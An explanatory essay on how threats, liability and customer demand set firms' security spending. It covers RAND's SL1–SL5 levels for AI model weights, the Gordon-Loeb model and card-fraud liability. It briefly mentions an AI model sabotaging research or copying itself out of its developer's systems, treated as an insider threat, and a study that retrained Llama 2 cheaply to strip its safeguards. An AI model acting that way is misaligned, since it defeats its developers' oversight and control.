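# How threats and customer demands set the level of security that firms pay for

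## Attackers, security levels and who bears the loss

Information security means protecting data and computer systems from unauthorized access. Since about 2000, economists have studied it as a business expense, asking how much protection firms will buy and why they so often leave known weaknesses in place. These questions matter most for companies that hold something a foreign government might want to steal, which recently came to include developers of artificial intelligence (AI).

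A company can keep out nearly every criminal who tries its systems and still be vulnerable to a determined intelligence service. Its engineers may know this, and its managers may have looked at the price of better protection and decided to accept the risk. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, gave an example when it announced a study of theft from AI developers. An amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs an AI model, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 percent chance with the same attack.

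These are experts' estimates, not counts of real attacks. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND asked experts about a single attempt at one step of a theft, not the whole theft, against an average technology company with only basic protections. The figures therefore don't show how a well-defended firm would fare. RAND also catalogued 38 methods of attack, eight of which are probably out of reach for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A firm that worries only about criminals has no reason to guard against those eight, so it can meet its own security goals and still be open to all of them.

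### What a threat model is

A threat model is a statement of which attackers a product or firm should withstand, and what means those attackers have. Without one, the word "secure" is meaningless. A front-door lock that keeps out a passer-by will not keep out police with a battering ram, but buyers don't consider the lock defective for that reason.

The same holds for expensive hardware. Makers of AI chips sell features that shield data while the chip is working on it, but their threat models exclude physical attacks (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*). Buyers can reasonably call such a chip secure if they fear only remote hackers, but not if they also fear an intruder with a probe in the server room.

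Thiergart and colleagues drafted their standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together security staff from AI developers, data-centre companies and government. They open it with their own threat model, which assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years, up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. The attacker might want the AI models, the research and software from which a rival could build similar ones, or the data that flows in and out. They want to keep these things secret, but also intact and working, since a state might prefer sabotage to theft. The routes of attack they consider include bribed employees, compromised suppliers, break-ins and signals that leak from the hardware.

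The draft treats an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers as a kind of insider threat, but leaves measures specific to that danger to later versions. It states this limit so that readers can dispute it.

### The ladder of attackers and RAND's five levels

General guides to computer security have moved away from fixed levels and now tend to let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND saw that two companies could follow the same guide and still reach very different conclusions about what it takes to stop the same attacker. So it sorted attacks into five classes by the resources behind them and defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

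RAND drew up the security levels for model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, according to figures RAND cited in 2024. To run the model, the thief also needs its architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power, which RAND said costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

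| Level | What a system at this level can do | People and time behind the attack | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stops amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Likely stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Likely stops criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
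| SL4 | Likely stops most standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same attackers and security levels to AI companies' research know-how, which is harder to protect than model weights because an employee can give it away in conversation.

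SL3 covers both criminal syndicates and disgruntled researchers. A researcher has far less money than a syndicate but already has a badge and a password. RAND grouped the two because defending against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap.

The state service one level above the syndicate has ten times its budget, but its main advantages are legal cover, which means its staff need not fear arrest at home, and the ability to intercept traffic on communication networks. The budgets in the table cover a single operation and leave out what the attacker already owns. This matters a good deal for zero-days, software flaws that attackers can use before the maker knows of them or has fixed them. RAND warns against assuming that an attack requiring a $500,000 browser flaw will deter anyone with less to spend, because a state that found the flaw for an earlier operation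 pays very little to use it again.

A state-level attacker is an intelligence service or military unit, or a group with comparable money, skill and legal cover. Such attackers occupy the top two levels, SL4 and SL5, which differ in how much priority the attacker gives the target. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-class ones. The small number is unsurprising given the budgets involved. In 2020 the US Department of Defense had at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations, and a single billion-dollar operation would have used more than a quarter of that sum. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research and once worked on security at the AI developer Anthropic, discussed priority in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He said that SL4 might suffice for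 a company that China wants to hack but that is "number 400 on their priority list".

The SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, is a good example of such a list in use. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, described it in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. State attackers installed back doors in 18,000 organisations, then went further in only a little over 200, which they had picked as high-value targets. The remaining victims, roughly 99% of the total, did not interest the attackers enough for them to use the back doors.

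A firm therefore does not choose its own rank as a target. It can move from number 400 to number 4 because it invented something, or because a foreign government changed its mind about what is worth stealing, even if the firm's defences stay the same.

The levels are also less distinct than they look in a table. RAND describes its classes of attacker as thresholds along a continuum, and its experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A defence can still be useful even if a state can eventually beat it. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) that better security can force a state to spend more, wait longer and run a greater risk of discovery.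 He thinks a delay of some months could matter a great deal, because the victim may have a better system by then.

### Who loses when a defence fails

A breach can affect at least three parties: the firm that pays for the defence, the customer who buys the product, and outsiders who deal with neither.

Suppose a company sells cheap home cameras that all ship with the same password. Someone discovers the password and takes control of 50,000 cameras. Repairs and lost sales cost the maker $300,000 (all sums here are invented). The buyers learn that strangers could look into their living rooms, and they spend $700,000 worth of time and money on replacements. The intruder then uses the cameras to flood an online florist with junk traffic in the week before Mother's Day. The florist, which never bought a camera, loses $1 million in orders.

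The harm totals $2 million. The maker's $300,000 is the private loss, the part of a breach's harm that the breached firm itself bears. The other $1.7 million is the outside loss, which falls on customers, other firms or the public and which economists call an externality. A maker that considers only its own loss counts 15 percent of the harm. Liability, the legal or contractual duty to pay for a loss, can change that share without changing the total. If a court orders the maker to compensate the florist, the maker's private loss rises to $1.3 million.

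The maker's accounts don't directly include the losses of either the buyers or the florist. But buyers can choose another brand next time or refuse to pay for a camera with a shared password, if they can find out about the password before they buy. Some of their loss therefore comes back to the maker as lost sales. The florist has no purchase to withhold, so the maker bears none of its loss unless the law intervenes.

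Losses outside the firm can be very large. RAND cites an estimate of more than $10 billion for NotPetya, malware that destroyed data at many organisations.

A developer whose model weights are stolen keeps its own copy, and its customers may notice nothing because the service runs as before. The developer does suffer a private loss, since it no longer has exclusive control of something that cost a fortune to make. But a thief can also retrain the model to remove whatever limits the developer built in. Ladish's group did this to Llama 2, a model that Meta had released to the public, for a few hundred dollars. If someone used a stolen model far more capable than Llama 2 for an attack, most of the harm would fall on people who are neither its developer nor its customers. RAND considers it reasonable for firms to set their own threat models when only their own finances are at stake, but sees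 a problem when a breach could hurt society at large.

### The claim, and what would count against it

The claim is that firms secure their products only against the attackers their customers have reason to expect, such as criminals for a florist or spies for a foreign ministry. On this view, a firm whose customers are mostly florists will reach about SL3 at best, however much harm a state could do by breaking in.

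Many managers would probably not see this as negligence. According to *Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, in Issues in Science and Technology, businesses tend to regard protecting critical national assets as the government's job, and some say that if the government wants more security it should pay for it. Ladish makes a similar argument about AI developers. He grants that they have reasons to protect their weights, which are valuable property, and that most do not want to see harm done. He thinks those reasons might lead a developer to reach SL3, and perhaps some to reach SL4, but not SL5, partly because a developer that paid for SL5 would fall behind rivals that did not. He offered this as an informed guess in early 2024.

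The claim that a firm's security matches what its customers fear can easily become impossible to refute. If one infers what customers fear from what the firm protects them from, the two will always match. Evidence about threats has to come from elsewhere, such as recorded attacks on those customers or warnings they gave before the firm set its security level.

A firm would be a clear counterexample to this account if it paid for defence against state-level attackers even though few of its customers face any and no law or contract requires it. So would a firm that does not improve a weak product even though its customers are known targets of a state, can see the weakness and are free to leave. If the customers cannot see the weakness or cannot leave, the evidence is less clear. It would suggest that firms respond to the threats customers can make them care about, which is a narrower and less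 comforting claim. If liability shifts to a firm and its security spending does not change afterwards, something is wrong with the whole economic account.

A breach on its own is weak evidence of the security level a firm was aiming for, because a firm may aim for SL4 and miss through incompetence. The absence of a known breach is even weaker evidence, since the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

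AI developers may be the hardest case, because they risk losing their own property more than their customers'. Thiergart and colleagues expect that as developers come close to automating AI research, a model's value will lie increasingly in the work it does inside the company and less in what customers pay to use it. A developer in that position might defend itself against states to protect its own property, even if no customer asked it to. If one reached SL5 for that reason, the claim about customers would be false, though the broader idea that firms buy the protection that pays would still hold.

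## How a firm decides how much to spend on security

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, gave the standard mathematical form to the idea that firms buy security when it is worth the money. They treated security as an ordinary business expense and calculated the point beyond which spending another dollar on it brings less than a dollar of benefit.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

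The model describes a firm that has one thing to protect, such as a customer list or a strategic plan, and faces one possible attack on it. It uses four quantities:

- L, the potential loss, is the money the firm would lose in a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks at all.
- v, the initial breach probability, is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security.
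- z is the amount of extra spending.
- S(z, v) is the breach probability after that spending.

A firm that spends nothing more can expect an attack to cost it vL. Extra spending of z lowers the expected loss to S(z, v)L, so the firm gains the difference, minus what it spent:

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The firm chooses the z that makes this as large as possible. Gordon and Loeb assumed that every extra dollar lowers the breach probability by less than the dollar before it, and that no finite sum brings it down to zero. The firm should therefore go on spending while the next dollar saves more than a dollar of expected loss, and stop when it saves exactly one. To find that point, differentiate the expression with respect to z and set the result to zero:

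−S_z(z*, v) · L = 1

Here S_z is the change in breach probability per extra dollar, and z* is the best amount to spend. If the first dollar saves less than a dollar, each later one saves even less, so the best choice is to spend nothing.

L includes the chance of an attack, so a firm that would lose $100 million in a successful attack, and sees a one-in-ten chance of an attempt, uses an L of $10 million. Gordon and Loeb held that chance fixed, so security spending in their model lowers only the chance that an attack succeeds.

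They also assumed that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it considers a certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $100 million equally bad. They thought this reasonable for most breaches but not for one that could ruin the firm, and they did not intend the model for national assets or other cases where the loss could be catastrophic. A firm that fears ruin would spend more than the model implies. Applying the model to attacks by states therefore goes beyond its intended use, and the resulting estimates are rough at best.

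### What a dollar of security buys

One needs a formula for S to calculate a spending amount from the model. Gordon and Loeb analysed two families of formulas, which differ in how much spending helps a firm that starts out very vulnerable.

In the divisor family, spending divides the initial breach probability:

S = v / (az + 1)^b

The constants a and b measure how productive the spending is. If b is 1 and a is 1 per $1 million, the first $1 million halves the breach probability, whether that probability started at 10 percent or 90 percent. The best amount to spend is z* = [(abvL)^(1/(b+1)) − 1]/a, or zero if the formula gives a negative number. This amount rises with v, so the most exposed firms spend the most.

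In the exponent family, spending raises the initial breach probability to a higher power:

S = v^(az + 1)

The best amount is z* = ln[1/(−avL ln v)] / (a ln v), again unless it is negative. Spending now helps an exposed firm much less, because squaring a breach probability of 0.4 lowers it to 0.16, while squaring 0.95 lowers it only to about 0.90. The best spending first rises with v and then falls back to zero, because a firm with a very high breach probability would have to pay too much for any noticeable improvement. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company that secretly wants to sell one of its business units. So many employees and business contacts know about the plan that even mild secrecy may cost more than it's worth.

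### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A firm would lose $100 million in a breach and is certain that someone will attack, so *L* is $100 million. Its breach probability follows the exponent family, with *a* = 0.1 per $1 million. Without new spending, criminals would succeed with probability 0.4 and a state's intelligence service with probability 0.95.

Against criminals, the first $1 million lowers the breach probability from 0.40 to about 0.365, which reduces the expected loss by $3.5 million. The firm spends about $14.2 million in total, which lowers the breach probability to 0.11. Its spending and remaining expected loss add up to about $25 million, compared with an expected loss of $40 million if it had spent nothing.

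Against the state, the first $1 million of security spending lowers the breach probability from 0.95 to about 0.945. That reduces the expected loss by just under half a million dollars, which is less than the amount spent, so the firm spends nothing. Its managers may have understood the danger and still concluded that no defense was worth the money.

If a breach by the state would also cost customers and the public $300 million, the total loss to society would be $400 million, and the first $1 million of security spending would save more than $1.9 million. The best level of spending for society would be about $130 million, but even at that level the probability of a breach would be about 0.49.

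The zero depends heavily on which family is used. The table shows the same calculation with the divisor family, with a still at 0.1 per $1 million and b set to 1.

| Attacker and losses counted | Exponent family: best spending and remaining breach probability | Divisor family: best spending and remaining breach probability |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals, the firm's own $100 million | $14.2 million, 0.11 | $10.0 million, 0.20 |
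| State, the firm's own $100 million | Nothing, 0.95 | $20.8 million, 0.31 |
| State, all $400 million | $130 million, 0.49 | $51.6 million, 0.15 |

With the divisor family, the firm spends more to defend against the state than against criminals, but still well under half of what would be best for society. The finding that the firm underspends is therefore more robust than the finding that it gives up defending against the state entirely.

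There is little evidence about which family is closer to reality. Hideyuki Tanaka and Kanta Matsuura found that the exponent family fitted email viruses better than the divisor family did. But Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, called this support "rather remote", because they had compared only those two families and some other formula might fit better than either. He also noted that in the exponent family, no amount of spending makes any difference if v is exactly 1, which he thought could not describe any real threat.

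A state that can choose among dozens of attack methods seems to resemble Gordon and Loeb's leaky secret, because closing one route leaves the others open. That is a reason to take the exponent family seriously for state-level attackers, but it's only an analogy.

### The 37 percent ceiling

In both families, the best spending never exceeds vL/e, where e is about 2.718, or about 37 percent of the loss the firm would expect without new security. In the worked example, this limit is $14.7 million against criminals, and the firm spends $14.2 million. The best amount is often far below the limit. In the divisor family with b equal to 1, it never exceeds 25 percent of vL.

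Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every formula that meets their conditions. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) reports that Yuliy Baryshnikov and Marc Lelarge later proved independently that it holds whenever S is log-convex in spending. Log-convexity means that no dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining breach probability than the dollar before it.

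The proof in Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, takes only a few lines. Let S* be the breach probability at the best spending z*. Log-convexity means that the curve of ln S never dips below its tangent at z*, and the stopping rule fixes the slope of that tangent at −1/(LS*). Following the tangent back to zero spending gives

ln v ≥ ln S* + z*/(LS*)

With u = z*/(LS*), this rearranges to z* ≤ vL · ue^(−u). Since ue^(−u) is at most 1/e, z* is at most vL/e.

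Gordon and Loeb's ceiling on security spending can fail when each additional dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk. Willemson's 2006 paper, *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considers threats that a firm can eliminate if it pays enough. It uses the formula S = v(1 − z/c)^k, where c is the price of complete security. With k close to 2, the best amount to spend is close to 50 percent of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb had ruled out complete security, but Willemson showed that the far end of the curve can be reshaped to meet all their conditions without changing the result. When he dropped a technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, the best amount could approach 100 percent of the expected loss.

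Hausken (2006), in *Returns to information security investment*, showed another way for the best level of spending to exceed the ceiling, using formulas in which the first dollars achieve little and later ones achieve more. Defence against a state may well work this way, since a half-finished programme leaves the easier routes open. Large fixed costs, such as a separate building or a rebuilt network, have a similar effect. Gordon and Loeb noted that a fixed cost raises total spending as a share of the expected loss, and that if it is large enough, the firm does best to spend nothing. Security against states may therefore be closer to an all-or-nothing purchase than to one that managers increase a little each year.

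### Losses that fall on others

The firm in the example leaves the $300 million of outside loss out of its calculation, and its managers have made no mistake in doing so. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) calls this "rational underinvestment." *Investing in Cybersecurity* recounts that Gordon and colleagues later extended the model to cover outside losses. The mathematics stays the same, but L now stands for everyone's loss, so the ceiling for society in the example is 37 percent of $380 million, or about $140 million.

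One remedy is to make the firm pay for more of the harm, as rules on liability for card fraud do. Under the exponent family, however, a small increase in liability may not change what the firm spends. In the example, the firm starts to spend against the state only when its own potential loss passes about $205 million. If a court made it bear $100 million of the $300 million outside loss, its own potential loss would rise to $200 million and it would still spend nothing. If it had to bear all $300 million, it would spend $130 million. Someone who observed only the smaller change might wrongly conclude that liability doesn't work.

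In the divisor family, by contrast, once a firm has started spending on security, any increase in its loss affects how much it spends. A weak response to a small shift in liability is therefore hard to interpret, especially when the attacker is a state.

### Buyers who cannot judge security

Customers can make a firm care about their share of the loss only if they can recognise a secure product when they see one.

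Suppose that a secure router costs $30 more to make than an insecure one, and that buyers would pay $50 more for it. Half the routers on sale are secure, but buyers cannot tell which. A sensible buyer then offers at most $25 extra for any router, since there is an even chance of getting a secure one. Makers of secure routers lose $5 on each sale and stop making them. Once buyers realise that only insecure routers are left, they stop offering anything extra, and buyers and makers lose the $20 they would have gained between them from each sale of a secure router.

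The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the example of used cars, where only the seller knows which ones are defective. In 2001 Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, applied the argument to computer security.

The lemons problem is probably worse for protection against states than for protection against criminals. The buyer of a used car discovers its faults after a few months of driving, but a product that a spy agency can break may work flawlessly for years. Top-tier state attacks seldom become public, so buyers often can't learn which products failed even in hindsight. Victims tend to notice criminal attacks when the attackers empty an account or demand a ransom.

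Firms are probably most likely to protect customers against the attackers they fear when those customers can test a product themselves or trust someone who does. A foreign ministry may fear spies intensely and still be unable to reward the supplier who stops them if it can't tell which supplier's product works.

### Depending on other firms' defences

A firm's security also depends on people it may have no contract with. Hal Varian, an economist, compared security to the walls around a town. A household that raises its stretch of the wall pays for all the bricks, but its neighbours get some of the protection. Each household builds less than the town as a whole would want and hopes that the others will build more, which economists call free riding.

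Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal examined a different danger, that careless neighbours may discourage a firm from protecting itself. Suppose that two firms share a network, and that an intruder who gets into one can always get into the other. An unprotected firm has a 30 percent chance of letting in an intruder directly from outside the network. A breach costs each firm $100 million, and a firm can spend $25 million to stop all intruders from entering it directly from outside.

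If its neighbour is protected, a firm can spend $25 million to avoid an expected loss of $30 million. If the neighbour is unprotected, intruders can still come through it, so the same $25 million only cuts the firm's chance of a breach from 51 to 30 percent, which reduces its expected loss by $21 million. Each firm therefore protects itself if it expects the other to do so, and otherwise doesn't. Both can end up unprotected, with an expected loss of $51 million each, when spending $25 million each would have kept them both safe.

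A household protected by a shared wall can build less as its neighbours build more, whereas a firm on a shared network has more reason to spend on security once its neighbours have done so. Lelarge showed that both patterns can arise among firms or users on a large network, and that in his model they spend too little in either case.

A firm that worries about attacks by states depends on the security of its software suppliers and the companies that run its data centres. Even perfect security of its own does little good if a state can get in through a supplier, so the firm's managers can reasonably cite the supplier's weakness as a reason not to pay for better security. A contract that requires both the firm and the supplier to improve can get around this problem, as can a large customer that buys from both and insists on the same standard.

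### Why most weak targets escape attack

Around 2011, only a small fraction of internet users appeared to come to harm each year, far fewer than the preceding discussion might suggest. Close to two billion people were online, and many of them had terrible passwords.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by the Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, explains why an attack that works on some victims can still lose money overall. For example, a criminal might get into someone's bank account by learning the name of that person's dog. Suppose, using invented numbers, that learning each name takes $1 of effort and that one name in a thousand opens an account holding $500. Trying a million people would cost $1 million and bring in $500,000.

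*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims, such as a mass email, from attacks that take separate work for each victim. An attacker who works victim by victim reaches far fewer people and so must choose richer ones to compensate. This is profitable only if a few targets hold most of the value and the attacker can tell from outside which they are.

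Unlike most florists, a company that builds fighter jets is not safe from such an attacker, because everybody knows what it has. A state also doesn't need to make money from an attack, so the economics that protect ordinary users do little for the firms that states care about. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) therefore limited his argument against planning for every possible attack to cases where the attackers are criminals after money. He accepted such planning where the stakes demand very high assurance.

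In Gordon and Loeb's terms, weak targets often escape because the chance of an attack is low, which makes L low. If the chance of an attack in the worked example is only 10 percent, the firm does best to spend nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile once that chance passes about 27 percent. At 50 percent the best amount is $6.6 million, and it reaches the original example's $14.2 million only when an attack is certain.

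Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that many companies have relied, without quite admitting it, on the assumption that nobody would bother to attack them. These companies, which they call trailing-edge organisations, have old software and too few security staff, and are slow to install updates. Murphy and Stone think the assumption was mostly right, because an attack needed skilled people at almost every step, there were far fewer skilled attackers than vulnerable firms, and some people with the skills preferred a well-paid software job to the risk of prison.

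AI weakens these limits because software can do more of the work. Murphy and Stone expect cheaper attacks to reach firms that were not worth attacking before. They also expect attackers to find and use new flaws sooner, so a firm that only matched the best defenders of 2025 would still be too slow. They think the affected firms may spend more as a result, but probably only after suffering substantial damage.

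The Gordon-Loeb model partly supports this. More frequent attacks raise L, which raises the optimal spending. But if AI also makes each attack more likely to succeed, it raises v, and in the exponent family the optimal spending falls to zero when v gets too high. In the worked example, this happens at a v of about 0.89.

Ebel and Mitra reached a related result by letting the attacker respond to the defence. They adapted a model of weapons deployment from around 1951, when researchers at RAND first posed the problem. The firm chooses its defence first, and the attacker sees how strong it is before deciding how many attempts to pay for. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the probability that at least one of y attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^y. The attacker gives up once s falls to 1 − e^(−c/G), where c is the cost of an attempt and G is the gain from a breach. Ebel and Mitra call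 the spending that lowers s to this level the "price of deterrence".

In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, if we read the units as millions of dollars, the firm would lose $10 million in a successful attack and the attacker would gain the same amount. An attempt costs the attacker $1 million and has a 75 percent chance of success against an undefended system. Full deterrence costs the firm about $6.9 million and, by their formulas, is also its best choice. Under Gordon and Loeb's rule, which assumes a single attack, the firm would spend only $1.7 million. Ebel and Mitra conclude that Gordon and Loeb's model generally understates what a prudent defender needs.

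If the cost of an attempt halves, as it might with cheap AI, the price of deterrence rises to about $14.4 million. That is more than the firm stands to lose, so its best choice changes from spending $6.9 million to spending nothing. Doubling the attacker's gain has the same effect, because only the ratio of cost to gain affects the price of deterrence. A state that wants something badly enough therefore puts the firm in the same position. This example uses the divisor family, so giving up against a determined attacker can be rational even if the exponent family is wrong.

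Real firms face many attackers, and few would stop spending on security because one of them had become unstoppable. The calculation still suggests that cheaper attacks could lead some firms to spend more and others to spend less. A florist that attackers used to ignore would have reason to start spending, while a firm that was barely keeping out a strong attacker might settle for keeping out weaker ones.

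### How firms actually set their budgets

Hardly any firms seem to do these calculations. Gordon and Loeb admitted that there is no simple procedure for finding the probabilities their model requires. Willemson wrote in 2006 that people still made most security decisions by rule of thumb and experience.

Later evidence suggests that many firms neglect security. Murphy and Stone cite UK government figures from 2025 in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, a second check besides the password. Just 19 percent had given staff any security training in the previous year. These measures are cheap and would probably pay for themselves at many firms. If so, the firms that lack them are spending less than their own interest requires, and losses that fall on others can't explain why.

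Accounting rules may matter more than estimates of loss. *Empirical Evidence on the Determinants of Cybersecurity Investments in Private Sector Firms* reports a survey in which firms clearly invested more in security when they treated it as an important part of their internal controls for financial reporting. A manager who has to satisfy an auditor may buy whatever the auditor checks for, whether or not it would stop the most likely attacker.

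A defender of the model could reply that it requires only that firms spend more when they expect to lose more, not that anyone solve equations. Firms do seem to respond in that way. Murphy and Stone, citing research by IBM, report that companies tend to raise their security spending dramatically after a successful attack. Managers learn from a breach that an attack is more likely, or more expensive, than they had thought. Waiting for an attack before spending more can even be sensible. A firm that doesn't know which of its systems attackers will choose might waste money by protecting all of them, and could do better to see which one is attacked first and repair the damage.

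I find this reply persuasive for crime, where the losses are visible and usually bearable.

Espionage puts much less pressure on firms to spend more on security. A spy who copies a file leaves the original in place and has every reason to hide the theft, so the firm may never notice it. If the firm raises its budget only after noticing a breach, it will not respond to an undetected theft.

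## Payment cards: moving the loss moves the spending

Payment cards are a good test of whether a firm does more to prevent a loss when it has to bear more of it. Card fraud, unlike espionage, usually shows up on a bank statement. Criminals commit it for money, and banks and card networks count what they take. The rules on who bears the loss have also differed between countries and changed over time.

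### Cash machines in the United States and Britain

Suppose a customer finds a cash withdrawal on her statement that she did not make, but the bank's records show that her card and PIN were used. In the early 1990s, whether she got her money back depended largely on which country she lived in.

In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson described how a court in the United States accepted a customer's word over that of the bank's experts. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, then required banks to refund every disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. Some customers abused this, but Anderson cited an estimate that their false claims cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year. He thought the rule had encouraged banks to adopt encryption and video.

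British banks insisted that their systems were never at fault. They said that a customer who complained of a "phantom withdrawal" must be lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have used the card. The banks argued that a security flaw would cause disputed withdrawals all over the country, whereas most happened near the customer's home or workplace. But thefts by bank staff would produce the same local pattern. Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 employees that issued cards and PINs through its branches might expect about two such thefts every working day.

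Although British banks could pass the loss to their customers, they spent more on security than American banks and still suffered more fraud, according to a later paper, *Information Security Economics*. The paper suggests that this may have been moral hazard, which means that people take less care when someone else bears the cost. Staff who knew that the bank would dismiss any complaint had little reason to be careful or, if they were dishonest, to fear discovery. Banks that turned complaints away also kept no central record of them, so they could not see where the fraud was happening.

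British banks may have spent some of their security money on the wrong things. Anderson, in *Liability and Computer Security*, argued that many security systems are at least as much about shedding liability as about reducing risk. A bank that expects to tell a judge that its system is infallible may want equipment that sounds impressive in court. The equipment's designers worried about skilled codebreakers, but most of the fraud Anderson found came from blunders and bad management. Some banks, for example, printed the full account number on receipts. A thief could watch a customer type her PIN, pick up the receipt she dropped and forge her card.

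American banks also had weak security. At least 1,000 of them processed their own transactions, but by late 1990 only 300 of their processing centres had installed the locked-down computers that Visa and Mastercard recommended for handling PINs. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence of how much liable banks spend on security than of how well they spend it.

The evidence is only suggestive. Anderson interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read victims' statements and drew on his own work designing encryption equipment for banks. He was also working for one side of a dispute, as an expert witness when 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million in refunds (Anderson, 2015, *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*). The United States and Britain also differed in many ways besides their refund rules, and two countries make a very small sample.

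The banks' own error figures are perhaps more persuasive. In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions made each day. During the lawsuit that figure rose to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 34,000. Anderson's best guess was 1 in 10,000, at which rate about one customer in four would have a problem over a lifetime of weekly withdrawals. A bank that has to refund disputed withdrawals will at least know how many there are. Anderson noted in *Claims Involving Electronic Payment Systems* that British banks later limited customers' liability for such transactions to £50.

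### The US liability shift of October 2015

For decades, American cards stored account details on a magnetic stripe, which a criminal could copy onto a blank card. Chips are much harder to copy, but they only help if the card has one and the shop can read it. When someone used a forged card in a shop, the bank that had issued the real card generally bore the loss, so the shop had little reason to replace its terminal.

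The US payments industry began moving to chip cards in 2011. In October 2015 the card companies changed their rules to make merchants liable for fraud on chip cards if they had not installed a chip reader or did not use it as agreed (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018, *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, a Federal Reserve study). The change was in private contracts, not a law.

Suppose a criminal copies the stripe of a chip card and uses the forgery to buy a $600 television. Before October 2015, the bank would normally have lost the $600. Under the rule that took effect that month, the shop loses it if its terminal reads only stripes, and the bank loses it if the shop has a working chip reader. The bank also bears the loss if it never gave its customer a chip card, so banks and shops both had a reason to upgrade.

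Both did so quickly. In September 2015, 392,000 merchant locations accepted Visa's chip cards. A year later 1.46 million did, according to Visa's *One Year Anniversary of U.S. Chip Card Launch Marks Significant Progress* (2016). By March 2019 the number had passed 3.5 million, and CU Times' *EMV Chip Adoption Credited With 76% Drop in Card-Present Fraud* (2019) reported that 509 million Visa chip cards were in circulation, more than three times as many as in September 2015.

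The timing fits the economic account well, but there was no control group. Banks had issued about 160 million Visa chip cards before the liability shift, and criminals had stolen details of 40 million cards from the retailer Target in 2013, which would have worried merchants under any liability rule. Still, a merchant who had ignored chips for four years and then bought a reader around the time she became liable was probably responding to the liability.

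Some store owners never bought a chip terminal. About a quarter of US storefronts still did not accept chip cards in March 2019, according to Visa figures reported by PYMNTS, a payments news site. This may have been sensible for some owners. Few criminals use a forged card to buy a $4 coffee, so a café might lose less to fraud than a new terminal would cost.

### How far fraud fell, and where it went

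Counterfeit fraud fell by 82 percent at merchants that accepted chips, according to Visa's *Card-present counterfeit fraud down by 82% thanks to chip* (2018). Visa's *Chip technology helps reduce counterfeit fraud by 76 percent* (2019) puts the fall at 76 percent.

These figures leave out the merchants that had not upgraded, where criminals could take their forged cards instead. In January 2017, according to PYMNTS, Visa reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen by 52 percent at merchants with chip terminals but by only 14 percent across all merchants. Merchants with chip terminals then handled 49 percent of payment volume. If fraud was originally proportional to payment volume, these figures imply that it rose by roughly a fifth at merchants without chip terminals. This rough calculation suggests that these merchants faced more fraud just as they became liable for it.

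The Federal Reserve's figures come from a survey of all the general-purpose card networks, not just Visa.

| Type of card fraud | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | $3.05 billion | $2.62 billion | −14% |
| Lost or stolen cards | $0.73 billion | $0.81 billion | +11% |
| All in-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | −21% |
| All remote fraud (online, telephone and mail) | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | +35% |
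| All card fraud | $7.07 billion | $7.48 billion | +6% |

In-person fraud fell by $770 million in a year, while remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion. Chips don't protect online payments, where the shop receives only a typed card number. Growth in online shopping explains only part of that rise, because the value of remote payments grew by 11 percent, much less than remote fraud did. Total fraud was about 13.5 cents per $100 of card spending in both years.

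Gerdes and colleagues think that chips contributed to the shift to online fraud, along with a growing supply of better tools for it, and they warn against inferring much from two years of data. Even without chips, criminals might have stolen more online than before, and just as much in shops, so the chips may have prevented some fraud rather than only moving it online.

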